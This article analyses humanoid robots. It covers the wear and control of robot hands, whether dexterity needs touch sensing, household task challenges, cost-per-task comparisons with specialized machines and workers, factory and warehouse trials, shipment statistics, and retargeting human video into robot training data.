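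Slim fingers put heavy strain on the thin cables that move them. If a tendon acts one centimetre from the centre of the joint, it needs 400 newtons of tension to produce the 4 newton-metres in the earlier example. That is like hanging a 40-kilogram weight from the cable each time the finger presses hard. The cable must also bend with the wrist. According to *The forearm is the new hand*, an analysis of Tesla's patents, after long industrial use the cables saw through their guides, slack builds up, and joints stop moving independently. Just one millimetre of slack on a pulley with a one-centimetre radius lets the joint drift by about six degrees, which moves the tip of an eight-centimetre finger by eight millimetres.

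Hard figures on lifetimes are rare, but 杨 quotes some from Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a Chinese company that makes robot hands. Zhang says that a hand with many joints and touch sensors costs from over 100,000 yuan to several hundred thousand, and lasts a few weeks, or two to three months, in continuous industrial work. A 150,000-yuan hand that runs around the clock for two months costs about 100 yuan an hour, not counting the rest of the robot or its other hand. Zhang has a reason to stress the problem, because his company offers a tendon that can be replaced in three minutes at almost no cost. Replacing the tendon also doesn't fix worn motors, gears or sensors.

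Prices of robot hands are falling as Chinese suppliers compete, but Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that makers have yet to prove that multi-finger hands can do industrial tasks reliably at a competitive cost. The research firm GGII, cited by 杨, still expects sales of dexterous hands in China to grow from about 19,200 in 2025 to 70,200 in 2026.

Robots also bump their hands into things. Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist* explains that a hand for Atlas must lift heavy objects and survive hitting a table. The company says the new hand is strong enough for factories and has simplified, modular parts that make repairs easier, but 김 does not say how long it lasts. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes Rodriguez calling hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in which the designer always gives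 something up. IEEE Spectrum, which interviewed him, concluded that hands squeezed into human size are for now good only for research and demonstrations.

Even a durable hand is hard to control. In 2008 Benjie Holson, the colleague whom Brooks quotes on the limits of teleoperation, worked on a robot with a 22-DoF, cable-driven hand on one arm and a big two-finger gripper on the other. He recalls in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that the hand was "crazy hard" to control and that he used the gripper for most remote-controlled tasks. Learned policies have since made this easier, but Zhang says the industry still has no mature way of getting a hand with 20 or 30 DoF to do real work.

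### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks thinks that control is the harder problem and that today's training methods can't solve it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can handle things about as well as people do.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
3. Learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a form that kept the right information. Nobody has an equivalent for touch.
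4. Companies train humanoids on video of people and on teleoperation, which record almost no touch or force.
5. So more of the same data will not produce dexterity.

The first step partly describes what the companies say they want. A company could sell a robot that does one factory job or only folds laundry even if the step were false, but the step does apply to the promise of a machine that can take over any manual job.

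Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

She does light it, though, and she can still see and has feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. The film shows that fingertip touch makes people much faster and surer at a task they can still do without it. Rivière and Denain found that robots are also slow, typically three to ten times slower than people, although missing touch is only one of several possible reasons.

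The third step is a good analogy. Speech recognition, for example, usually starts by cutting sound into short frames and sorting it into frequency bands, a technique that owes much to telephone engineering. Brooks points out that people have never had a technology for recording and replaying touch. Still, three successes don't prove that a learning system needs a format made for touch, since it might get the same information some other way.

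A camera on the wrist is one possible way for a robot to sense force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that such a camera shows the rubber fingers deforming as they grip, or a knife bending as it crushes the bread, which lets a policy infer force. If a rubber fingertip gives by one millimetre for every two newtons, a camera that can make out a tenth of a millimetre measures force in steps of 0.2 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams. That is coarse compared with a human fingertip, but enough for spreading peanut butter. The method fails when the camera can't see the contact. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* gives the example of finding one shirt by feel in a crammed gym bag.

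Brooks is mostly right about the data in the fourth step, though the reason may be cost more than conviction. In Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia says a complete camera costs about 12 dollars and a force-torque sensor costs thousands. He thinks vision-only models are popular largely because cameras are cheap and common.

One of several ways around the gap is a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, which Brooks himself describes. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, parallel to their own and about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements, and its touch sensors record what it meets. The wearer feels only force at the joints, though Brooks first wrote that the device also stimulated the fingertips, then corrected himself. Even so, the recordings pair human finger movements with touch data,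 which video can't provide.

According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's 2026 model takes input from fingertip touch sensors that detect a force of three grams, and from palm cameras that can see what the hand hides from the head. The company shows the robot unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a pill from an organizer, pushing exactly five millilitres from a syringe and picking metal parts out of a cluttered box. It says vision-only policies could not do this kind of work before. The announcement includes no success rates and no trial with the touch sensors switched off, so it doesn't show how much of the skill comes from touch.

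Boston Dynamics partly avoids recordings by training the new Atlas hand through trial and error in simulation, varying friction, motor strength and the shapes of objects, and then transferring the skill to the real robot. A simulator can calculate every contact force, which video lacks, but the calculations are imperfect, especially for soft or sticky things.

### Holson's household Olympics

In September 2025, Holson gave people a way to test the prediction in the fifth step. He set 15 household tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold in each of five events. The robot could have wheels, but it had to be a general-purpose machine working without remote control, shown in an uncut video at normal speed. It could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. He chose tasks he thought would require more than cameras, simple grippers and modest precision, and he expected the hardest to take a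 year or more.

Robots completed most of the tasks within about three months. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot policies, did most of these by giving its existing VLA extra training on each task, usually with under nine hours of new data. Its paper *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots with simple grippers, and some of the robots were fixed in place. Holson learned on a visit that they had no force sensing. The table shows the status of the tasks when he set a second, harder round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

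| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Go through a push door with a round knob | IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds |
| Go through a self-closing push door | Unclaimed |
| Go through a self-closing pull door | Physical Intelligence |
| Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Physical Intelligence |
| Turn a sock inside out | Physical Intelligence, with about eight hours of data |
| Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out | Unclaimed; the gripper doesn't fit in the sleeve |
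| Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels | Physical Intelligence |
| Make a peanut butter sandwich | Physical Intelligence |
| Find the right key and turn it in a lock | Physical Intelligence, but not one-handed |
| Roll matched socks | Sunday Robotics |
| Use a dog-poop bag | Physical Intelligence |
| Peel an orange | Only with a metal tool, which breaks the rules |
| Wipe a counter, wash a greasy pan, clean peanut butter off the gripper | Physical Intelligence |

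These results count heavily against the strong version of Brooks's conclusion. Holson expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing, and he now says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. His change of view carries some weight because Brooks had relied on his account of the limits.

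The results are weaker evidence of everyday usefulness. The policies succeeded 52 percent of the time on average. At that rate, a robot doing three such chores in a row would complete all three about one time in seven. The generous time limit also allowed for the slowness that numb fingers cause, so the woman with the match would have passed easily.

Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson expects similar trouble with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He says each step towards wider ability seems to take ten times as much data.

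Humanoids still struggle with tools that require force. At the robot games of August 2026, they broke sprint records but had trouble hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of practical tasks is recognizing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. A sense of touch and better judgement would both help with that.

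One industrial result supports the other side. According to Rivière and Denain, the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors on floppy cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99 percent reliability. Those robots repeat one job in a place arranged for it, so they don't contradict Brooks on general dexterity. But Brooks also predicted in 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, and CATL's result makes that forecast look pessimistic.

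### Jobs for fingers and jobs for two arms

Physical Intelligence's failures were mechanical. Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't get under the skin of an orange. A slimmer gripper might fix the first problem and a metal tool could fix the second, so neither is evidence that a robot needs five fingers.

The unclaimed version of the key task comes closer to showing it. Holson wanted the robot to catch the keys in one hand, find the correct one and use it without using the other hand. Physical Intelligence's robot could pick the keys up from the table, and it used both grippers to turn the correct key around. A second arm can do much of what extra fingers do if it is free and the robot has time. Folding, wiping, spreading, packing and most carrying therefore need two arms and good control, not fingers. Holson expected the spray bottle to require a separately moving finger,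 but two grippers were enough for that task too.

Fingers are hard to replace when one hand must hold an object and operate it at the same time, as when one hand runs a drill while the other steadies the wood. Holson's second round contains clearer examples, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, or sorting a hand of cards without showing them. Reaching into places that cameras can't see also requires touch, though a gripper with good sensors might be enough.

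Many of these jobs need fingers only because nobody has adapted the workplace for simpler grippers. A factory that fills syringes can clamp each one in a holder and push the plunger with a rod. Nobody will install a holder in a kitchen for every jar, bottle and pair of scissors, so the extra cost of fingers is easier to justify in homes than on assembly lines.

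## What one general machine costs against several specialized ones

Fingers and legs add to a robot's price, and the owner earns that money back only through the work the robot completes. The useful comparison between a humanoid and a specialized machine is therefore the cost of one task done properly:

*cost per good task* = *H* / (*r·q*)

Here *H* is what the machine costs per hour, *r* is the number of attempts it makes in an hour, and *q* is the share of attempts that succeed. The hourly cost is itself a sum:

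*H* = (*P* + *I*)/(*L·h*) + *M/h* + *E* + *s·w*

*P* is the purchase price and *I* is the cost of integration (installing the machine and fitting it to the job). The machine lasts *L* years and works *h* hours a year. Maintenance and software cost *M* a year, and energy costs *E* an hour. Each machine takes a share *s* of a supervisor's time, which costs *w* an hour.

Much of the dispute is about *h*. A specialized machine costs its owner nearly as much idle as working, while a general one can move on to another job. But the general machine is usually slower, so *r* is lower.

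### Prices in late 2026

Agility Robotics has disclosed the most detailed prices, because it had to file its accounts before joining the stock market. Crowe (2026), *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, describes two offers for the newest Digit. A customer can buy the robot for about 200,000 dollars, plus 20,000 for deployment and 36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Renting costs 25,000 dollars for deployment, then 8,500 a month including software and maintenance. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, buying comes to about 400,000 dollars and renting to 535,000.

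Home robots cost far less. In October 2025, the company 1X opened orders for NEO, a bipedal humanoid for the home, at 20,000 dollars or 499 dollars a month. A household that rents one and uses it for two hours of chores a day pays about 8 dollars an hour, not counting the remote operators 1X planned to use for chores the robot hadn't learned.

Specialized machines rarely have list prices, since much of the cost is in fitting them to one site. The blog Live in the Future gives one figure, 1,900 dollars a month for a Brightpick warehouse picking robot, and calculates a cost per task of 3.5 cents for that robot, 53 cents for a humanoid like Digit and 60 cents for a person. But it assumes the picking robot works every hour of the year and the humanoid only 4,000 hours. At 4,000 hours for both, the picking robot's cost rises to 7.6 cents per task. The comparison also involves different jobs, picking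 single items and carrying whole totes, the plastic crates that warehouses use.

### A job that runs all day

Suppose a warehouse has to move 1.2 million totes a year from one conveyor to another, over two shifts totaling 4,000 hours. The table compares a humanoid on Agility's purchase terms with a machine built only for this transfer.

| | Humanoid | Specialized machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200,000 | $100,000 |
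| Integration | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Service life | 5 years | 5 years |
| Maintenance and software per year | $36,000 | $15,000 |
| Energy per hour | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Supervision, at $30 an hour | One person for 10 robots | One person for 20 machines |
| Attempts per hour | 60 | 300 |
| Success rate | 98% | 99.5% |
| **Hourly cost** | $23.10 | $20.55 |
| **Cost per good move** | 39 cents | 7 cents |

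The 98 percent is the accuracy Agility reports for Digit "while on-task" at a Georgia warehouse, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The 60 moves an hour come from the blog, because nobody has published Digit's actual rate. The specialized machine's figures are illustrative, and its speed is well below the 1,000 cases an hour that Boston Dynamics claims for Stretch.

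The two machines cost about the same per hour, but the specialized one does as much work as about five humanoids. It would still be much cheaper per move if the warehouse had to stop while it was installed. If installation took ten days and each lost day cost 20,000 dollars, its cost per move would rise from 7 cents to 10.

The humanoid's cost compares better with a human worker's. Sankar's *Agility Robotics* (2026), an investor's reading of the company's filing, puts warehouse labour at 24 to 28 dollars an hour, including taxes and benefits. At 26 dollars an hour and 60 moves an hour, a worker costs 43 cents a move.

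### Four jobs that each take part of the day

Suppose a smaller site has four separate chores, such as emptying trolleys, feeding a packing machine, stacking crates and clearing returns. Each requires about 59,000 moves a year, which would take the humanoid 1,000 hours, so the four fill its 4,000 hours. Teaching it each chore after the first costs, say, 20,000 dollars. That adds 3 dollars to the hourly cost and brings the cost per move to 44 cents.

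Four specialized machines would each finish their year's work in about 200 hours and then sit idle. Each has a fixed cost of 75,000 dollars a year, which works out to 1.28 dollars per move. The site would pay about 300,000 dollars a year for the four machines, or 104,000 for one humanoid. For a single chore, the specialized machine is slightly cheaper, at 75,000 dollars a year against 83,000 for the humanoid, but with two chores the humanoid is cheaper.

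That result depends heavily on the price of the specialized machines. If each one cost less than about 54,000 dollars to install, including integration, four mostly idle machines would be cheaper than one busy humanoid. The chores also have to come at different times, because one humanoid can't do all four at once.

A worker would do the same chores for 43 cents a move, a cent less than the humanoid. For scattered work like this, the humanoid competes mainly with people, but also with general machines of other shapes. A wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers, priced at 100,000 dollars and otherwise equal, would do the chores for 36 cents a move.

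### Speed, failures and supervision

For any one task, there is a yearly volume above which the specialized machine becomes cheaper. If it costs *F* a year to own and *v* per move to run, and the general machine costs *c* per move, the break-even volume is:

*V* = *F*/(*c* − *v*)

In the example, *F* is 75,000 dollars, *v* is about 0.6 cents and *c* is 44 cents, so the break-even point is about 170,000 moves a year. That is about a seventh of what the specialized machine could do in a year on two shifts, so the machine pays for itself even if idle most of the time. The table shows how the result changes when the general machine does worse than assumed.

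| Change to the general machine | Its cost per good move | Specialized machine wins above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 cents | 170,000 moves a year |
| 90% success, with each failure costing $2 to put right | 71 cents | 110,000 |
| Two-year life instead of five | 80 cents | 95,000 |
| Half the speed | 89 cents | 85,000 |
| One supervisor per robot | 90 cents | 85,000 |
| Half the speed and one supervisor per robot | $1.81 | 40,000 |
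| 52% success, with each failure costing $2 to put right | $2.68 | 30,000 |

Each chore in the example needs 59,000 moves a year. At that volume, the humanoid still costs less than the specialized machine after any one of the first four setbacks, but it costs more in the last two rows. The 52 percent is the average success rate of Physical Intelligence's policies on Holson's household tasks. At that rate, most of the cost comes from correcting failures, which the table assumes takes a person four minutes each.

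Supervision matters most when robots are compared with human workers. A robot that needs its own minder costs 90 cents a move, and the minder could do the job alone for less than half that.

Sankar compares the cost of renting a Digit with the cost of a worker. At 8,500 dollars a month, a Digit working one shift costs about 49 dollars an hour, roughly double the cost of a worker. Its hourly cost matches the worker's at around 330 hours a month, or two shifts, if it works as fast as the person. At half the person's pace, it would have to run for about 650 of the 730 hours in a month to match that cost.

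Two years is a plausible guess at a robot's working life. Figure began retiring its whole Figure 02 fleet when the next model came out. Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025, which Sankar interprets as older robots leaving service before the five years were up. Hands could wear out even sooner. The many-jointed hand Zhang described, at about 100 yuan an hour, would add about $15 to the robot's hourly cost, although Digit does not use hands like that.

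### What mass production can and can't make cheaper

Each specialized machine needs its own engineering and sells in small numbers. Advocates of humanoids argue that one design for every job could sell in millions, like cars, and that its price would fall as a result. According to Sankar, the parts for one of Agility's Digit robots cost about 150,000 dollars at commercial launch. Agility expects that to fall to 75,000 dollars when it builds 1,000 robots a year, and to 30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between 1,000 and 10,000 robots a year, each doubling of output would cut the cost by about 24 percent.

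Agility is a long way from such numbers. It has built about ten of its newest model, according to Nexithon Technologies. Other companies are closer. Counterpoint Research estimates that the Chinese company AgiBot shipped around 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, although that figure includes a small model popular for hired entertainment.

When a robot's price falls, the cost of its work falls by a smaller proportion. If Digit's price fell by four fifths, to 40,000 dollars, the cost per move in the four-chore example would fall from 44 cents to 31. Maintenance and supervision, which can't be mass-produced, would then make up two thirds of the hourly cost.

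Specialized robots also already benefit more from mass production. China produced 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. A standard mass-produced robot arm is fairly general until engineers add the gripper, fixtures, guards and program for one job. That integration work costs 200,000 dollars in the example.

The advocates' best reply is that engineers have to repeat the integration work at every site, whereas a company could train a policy once and copy it to every robot it sells. If the copy worked at the next site without more training, the 20,000 dollars per extra chore would fall towards zero. Much of the economic case therefore depends on how well robots generalize.

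### One workstation at a time

Managers of a factory that is already running have another reason to consider a humanoid. They can give it one workstation, keep the fixtures and layout, and put the worker back if the robot fails. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) expects adoption to advance this way, with robots taking over single stations and single repetitive tasks. The garment factories it describes cannot find enough staff, so even a robot that does only one process may be worth having. Installing a specialized line may require managers to stop production, change the floor plan and count on the product staying the same.

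Sceptics reply that companies redesign plants all the time. A robot that takes over a person's workstation also inherits a layout arranged for human reach and pace, and a redesign could remove the chore altogether. The figures above support them at high volume, where ten lost days added only 3 cents a move, but at 59,000 moves a year the same stoppage would add about 68 cents.

BMW expanded and updated an assembly hall at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, using 3D simulations to sort out problems before parts reached the line, as Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The plant is also giving Figure 03, Figure's newer humanoid robot, a job that a redesign could in principle remove. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them in order on a trolley, which an automated tugger train or transport robot then takes to the assembly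 line. BMW calls humanoids a complement to its existing automation.

### BMW's sheet metal

The earlier trial at Spartanburg is the best-documented factory job a humanoid has done. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary six-axis arms welded them. Over 11 months, it worked more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts, and contributed to over 30,000 cars.

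Figure's robot averaged about 72 parts an hour over 1,250 hours. BMW's line required three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour, so the robot averaged 56 percent of the required rate. This may understate its working speed, because the 1,250 hours could include time spent waiting for the line. Figure set targets of more than 99 percent correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but reported no results for either in its announcement. It did report that the forearm failed more often than any other part.

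The trial was also smaller than Figure first suggested. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot had only practised outside production hours until sometime in March, when a single robot began doing the same limited chore on the live line. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the whole pilot used two robots. Still, a humanoid did a physically demanding job on a working car line for months, and BMW followed the trial with a second project.

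### Digit and Apollo in GXO's warehouses

GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, has tested humanoids from several makers. The best known are Agility's Digits in Flowery Branch, Georgia, which have moved more than 100,000 totes. At the 60 moves an hour assumed above, that would take one robot about 1,700 hours, or less than a year of single shifts. Agility lists three robots at GXO. Neither company has said how many hours the totes took, so outsiders can't calculate a cost per tote.

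GXO nevertheless plans to put Digits in two more warehouses in 2027, in North Carolina and Tennessee, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). In November 2026 it also agreed with Apptronik to work towards deploying as many as 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials in working warehouses begin in 2027, and the rollout follows only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. Deployment would start in late 2027 at the earliest.

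*物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Apollo reached 96 percent of the human baseline in tests of kitting, or gathering the parts for one order or product. GXO has more than 1,000 sites and 150,000 employees, so the 1,000 humanoid robots it plans to introduce would be about one per site. From early 2027, the company will also bring pallet-moving robots, robot arms and automatic sorters into its main US sites.

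GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, calls humanoids potentially "one of the most transformative applications of physical AI in logistics", but he has told investors that the company has not yet made a return on humanoids and that he expects one in a couple of years. The headline of Brady (2026), *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, sums up his view of what is missing.

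Agility's sales are also small. It reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, but in 2025 it had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. Most of those sales came from robots sold outright, and nearly two thirds of the total came from investors and other related parties. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, which would pay for three or four robots at the current rental price. Agility also has more than $300 million of orders for the new model, all from one related customer that wants 1,000 robots for three years if Agility meets certain milestones.

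### How fast humanoids work

Reported productivity figures vary widely, partly because the jobs differ so much. MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories remain "only half as efficient as humans". The chief executive of Aitu, a sewing-technology company, says its machines, which feed fabric to automatic sewing equipment, reach 20 to 30 percent of a worker's output, according to 潮新闻's Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). At a trade show, Aitu's prototype took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. It also needs different hands for different processes, which weakens the case for one general machine.

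Aitu told Xinhua a month later that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. Both claims can be true if the robot is cheap. At 20 to 30 percent of a worker's pace, a robot running three shifts does 60 to 90 percent of what one person does in one shift. To pay for itself in 18 months, the robot and its maintenance could cost no more than about 0.9 to 1.35 years of a garment worker's wages.

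Some robots beat people at narrow jobs. On a car safety equipment line, the G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics taps holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, which yields up to 40 percent more parts an hour. According to the company, a G2 also completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics maker without an error. Both jobs are steady and repetitive, so by the cost model a specialized machine would be a strong alternative. CATL's battery line, where humanoids plug in connectors at human speed, is a similar case.

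AgiBot has proposed a common unit for such claims, called the Worken. Koetsier (2026), in *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot*, describes it as the number of active robots, multiplied by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark such as an average worker. Ten robots that each work 100 autonomous hours at half a person's pace produce 500 Workens. The unit is stricter than operating hours because it excludes time when someone steers the robot remotely. It doesn't include cost, but dividing a robot's hourly cost by its output ratio gives the cost per Worken. The humanoid that costs 23.10 dollars an hour and works at half pace costs 46 dollars per Worken, while a worker costs 26 dollars for the same output.

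### Shipments and what buyers do with them

Most humanoids shipped don't go to factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research found that of the more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, over 60 percent went to entertainment, performance, research and data collection, and another 19 percent went to services such as guiding visitors. Factories and warehouses received 18 percent, or about 4,000 robots. China's factories produce that many industrial robots in less than three days. Worldwide, IFR counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024.

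Even robots that reach a buyer may not do much work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but that the number working was in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies.

Trackers disagree about how many humanoid robots have been shipped or installed, and disagree more about what they are used for. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of more than 13,000 shipments, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) reports 16,000 installations. For the first half of 2026, estimates range from about 19,100 shipments, reported by TechNode (2026), to nearly 25,000, IDC's figure in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Chinese makers account for over 97 percent of shipments in the lower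 count, while China's share in IDC's count is 77.9 percent. IDC's percentage may refer to robots delivered in China, because IDC estimated Chinese makers' share at around 95 percent for 2025.

The lower count also puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent of shipments. This seems compatible with Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes shop assistants, tour guides and hired performers, as it plausibly does. Helen Fang of HSBC, whose estimates cover China, says that about half of demand comes from factories, which conflicts with Counterpoint's figures.

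Factories plan to use far more humanoids than they have received so far. The carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 humanoids of its own design into its plants in 2026, according to 潮新闻, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology ordered 2,000. China's industry ministry wants the country to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of the year.

Global humanoid robot shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total for the year so far above 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Most of the growth came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake entertainment and research as the main sources of growth within five years.

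## Learning from video of people at work

A general-purpose robot makes economic sense only if teaching it another chore is cheap, and the cheapest records of chores are videos of people doing them. Teleoperation ties up a robot and an operator for every hour recorded, while egocentric video takes a head-mounted camera on someone who was going to fold the laundry anyway.

The video lacks much of what a policy needs, though, including the sensor readings and commands that imitation learning relies on. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the embodiment gap between people and robots, and notes that images alone can't fully determine the forces involved. Part of the case for a human-like body is that it reduces how much researchers have to fill in.

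### Which robot movement counts as the same?

Suppose a person reaches with a straight arm and grasps a cup 60 centimetres from the shoulder. If a robot with a 70-centimetre arm copied the angles of the person's joints, its hand would end up 10 centimetres past the cup. If it copied the path of the hand, it would reach the cup, but its elbow would be bent and might hit a shelf. A robot with a gripper can't wrap fingers round the cup, so it might copy only the places where the hand touched it. An engineer could also ignore the movement and program the robot only to put the cup where the person put it.

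Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. It has no single right answer, because each way of copying preserves something different. Copying joint angles preserves the most detail but only works if the robot has similar joints. Copying the result works for any body, but training then has to find the movement by some other means. On a robot with exactly human proportions and joints, all of these methods would be equivalent. No such robot exists, but the closer a robot's body is to a human's, the more of the recording its policy can use directly. This is the most precise form of Figure's argument for learning from everyday video.

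In practice, researchers combine these approaches. For the arm, many copy the path of the person's wrist and let the robot compute its own elbow position. For the fingers, some copy the human joint angles as closely as the robot hand allows.

### One clip, from a head camera to a robot

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the chip company NVIDIA and two American universities, describes a pipeline that could turn a ten-second clip of someone unscrewing a bottle cap in a kitchen into training data. At the study's 30 frames a second, the clip has 300 frames.

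First, software must work out how the camera moved, since the wearer turns and leans while working. It tracks points on fixed objects, such as the edge of the counter and the window frame, and infers the camera's path from how those points shift between frames. Engineers call this simultaneous localization and mapping, because the software also builds a rough map of the room as it goes.

A second program finds the hands. In each frame, it estimates the pose (position and orientation) of 21 points on each hand, including the wrist, relative to the camera. The estimates are worst when the bottle hides some fingers, and distance is hard to estimate from a single camera.

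The pipeline then combines the two results. If *T*ₜ is the camera's pose in the room at time *t*, and *H*ₜ is the wrist's pose relative to the camera, the wrist's pose in the room is their product:

*W*ₜ = *T*ₜ·*H*ₜ

If the person's head moves 20 centimetres to the left while the hand stays still, the hand moves 20 centimetres to the right relative to the camera. Multiplying by *T*ₜ adds the head's movement back, so the wrist's computed position doesn't change.

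A robot in another kitchen has no use for a position next to this particular window, however. The useful quantity is how the wrist has moved since the start of a short stretch of video:

Δ*W*ₜ = *W*₀⁻¹·*W*ₜ

This is the inverse of the first pose times the current pose. If *p* is the wrist's position and *R* its orientation, the change in position is *R*₀ᵀ(*p*ₜ − *p*₀), and the change in orientation is *R*₀ᵀ·*R*ₜ. The subtraction gives the wrist's movement, and *R*₀ᵀ expresses it relative to the way the hand was pointing at the start, so "forward" means forward from the hand rather than in a fixed direction in the room. For the bottle, Δ*W*ₜ might be a turn of 60 degrees with almost no shift.

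The wrist's change in pose from its starting point, *W*₀⁻¹·*W*ₜ, doesn't depend on where the scene takes place. Moving the whole scene would multiply every pose by a fixed transformation *G*, and (*G·W*₀)⁻¹·(*G·W*ₜ) still equals *W*₀⁻¹·*W*ₜ. The robot can apply the same change to its own wrist, wherever that wrist is, and its controller works out the arm's joint angles. This also makes the length of the arm matter less, as long as the robot can reach.

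The fingers need a different treatment, because the point of recording them is to preserve how they bend. Zheng and colleagues retarget the 21 points to the joints of a robot hand with 22 DoF, using an optimization that respects the hand's joint limits. A typical objective for this kind of problem is:

minimize over *q*: Σᵢ *w*ᵢ‖*f*ᵢ(*q*) − *s·x*ᵢ‖² + *λ*‖*q* − *q*ₜ₋₁‖²

subject to: *q*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *q* ≤ *q*ₘₐₓ

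Here *q* is the list of the robot hand's joint angles, *x*ᵢ is the position of the person's fingertip *i* relative to the wrist, *s* scales that position for a larger or smaller hand, and *f*ᵢ(*q*) is where the robot's fingertip would be at joint angles *q*. The computer searches for angles that put the robot's fingertips as near as possible to the scaled human ones. The weight *w*ᵢ makes some fingers count more than others. The last term penalizes sudden jumps between frames, and the limits below it exclude angles the robot's joints can't reach.

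If the person bends a knuckle to 100 degrees and the robot's knuckle stops at 90, the optimization leaves that joint at 90 and bends the others slightly differently to bring the fingertip close. A three-millimetre error is harmless when the hand grips a bottle, but a pinch with a three-millimetre gap can't hold a playing card, so engineers often add a term for the distance between the thumb and each finger. A three-fingered hand has nothing to match the little finger, so the optimization drops the terms for that finger. For a gripper, it keeps little more than the distance between the person's thumb and fingers.

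The clip now resembles a robot recording, with images, an instruction such as "unscrew the cap" and a series of wrist changes and finger angles for each stretch. Zheng and colleagues train a VLA to predict the movements from the images and the instruction. The network learns to turn random numbers, in small steps, into the recorded movement.

The policy still hasn't controlled a robot, and a real robot's motors, cameras and joints differ from what the video shows. So Zheng and colleagues add a second stage, in which people and a teleoperated robot do the same 344 tabletop tasks with the same arrangement of cameras. Each task has about 30 human recordings and 5 robot ones, or about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data in total. The people wear the same motion-tracking gloves and wrist trackers that operators use to control the robot, so the two sets of movements are directly comparable.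 In a third stage, the policy trains on robot recordings of the specific job it will do.

### What a camera leaves out

Even a well-tracked clip lacks several things that a robot recording includes, and a human-like body makes up for some of them better than others.

| Missing from the video | Usual remedy | Does a human-like body help? |
|---|---|---|
| Movement commands | Hand tracking and retargeting, or latent actions | Yes, mostly through the hands |
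| Images of the robot's own hands | Inpainting, or some robot recordings | Yes, if its hands cover and grip objects as a person's do |
| The robot's viewpoint | A robot camera at head height | Yes, though a camera on a mast may do as well |
| The robot's joint readings | A placeholder during training, then robot recordings | A little |
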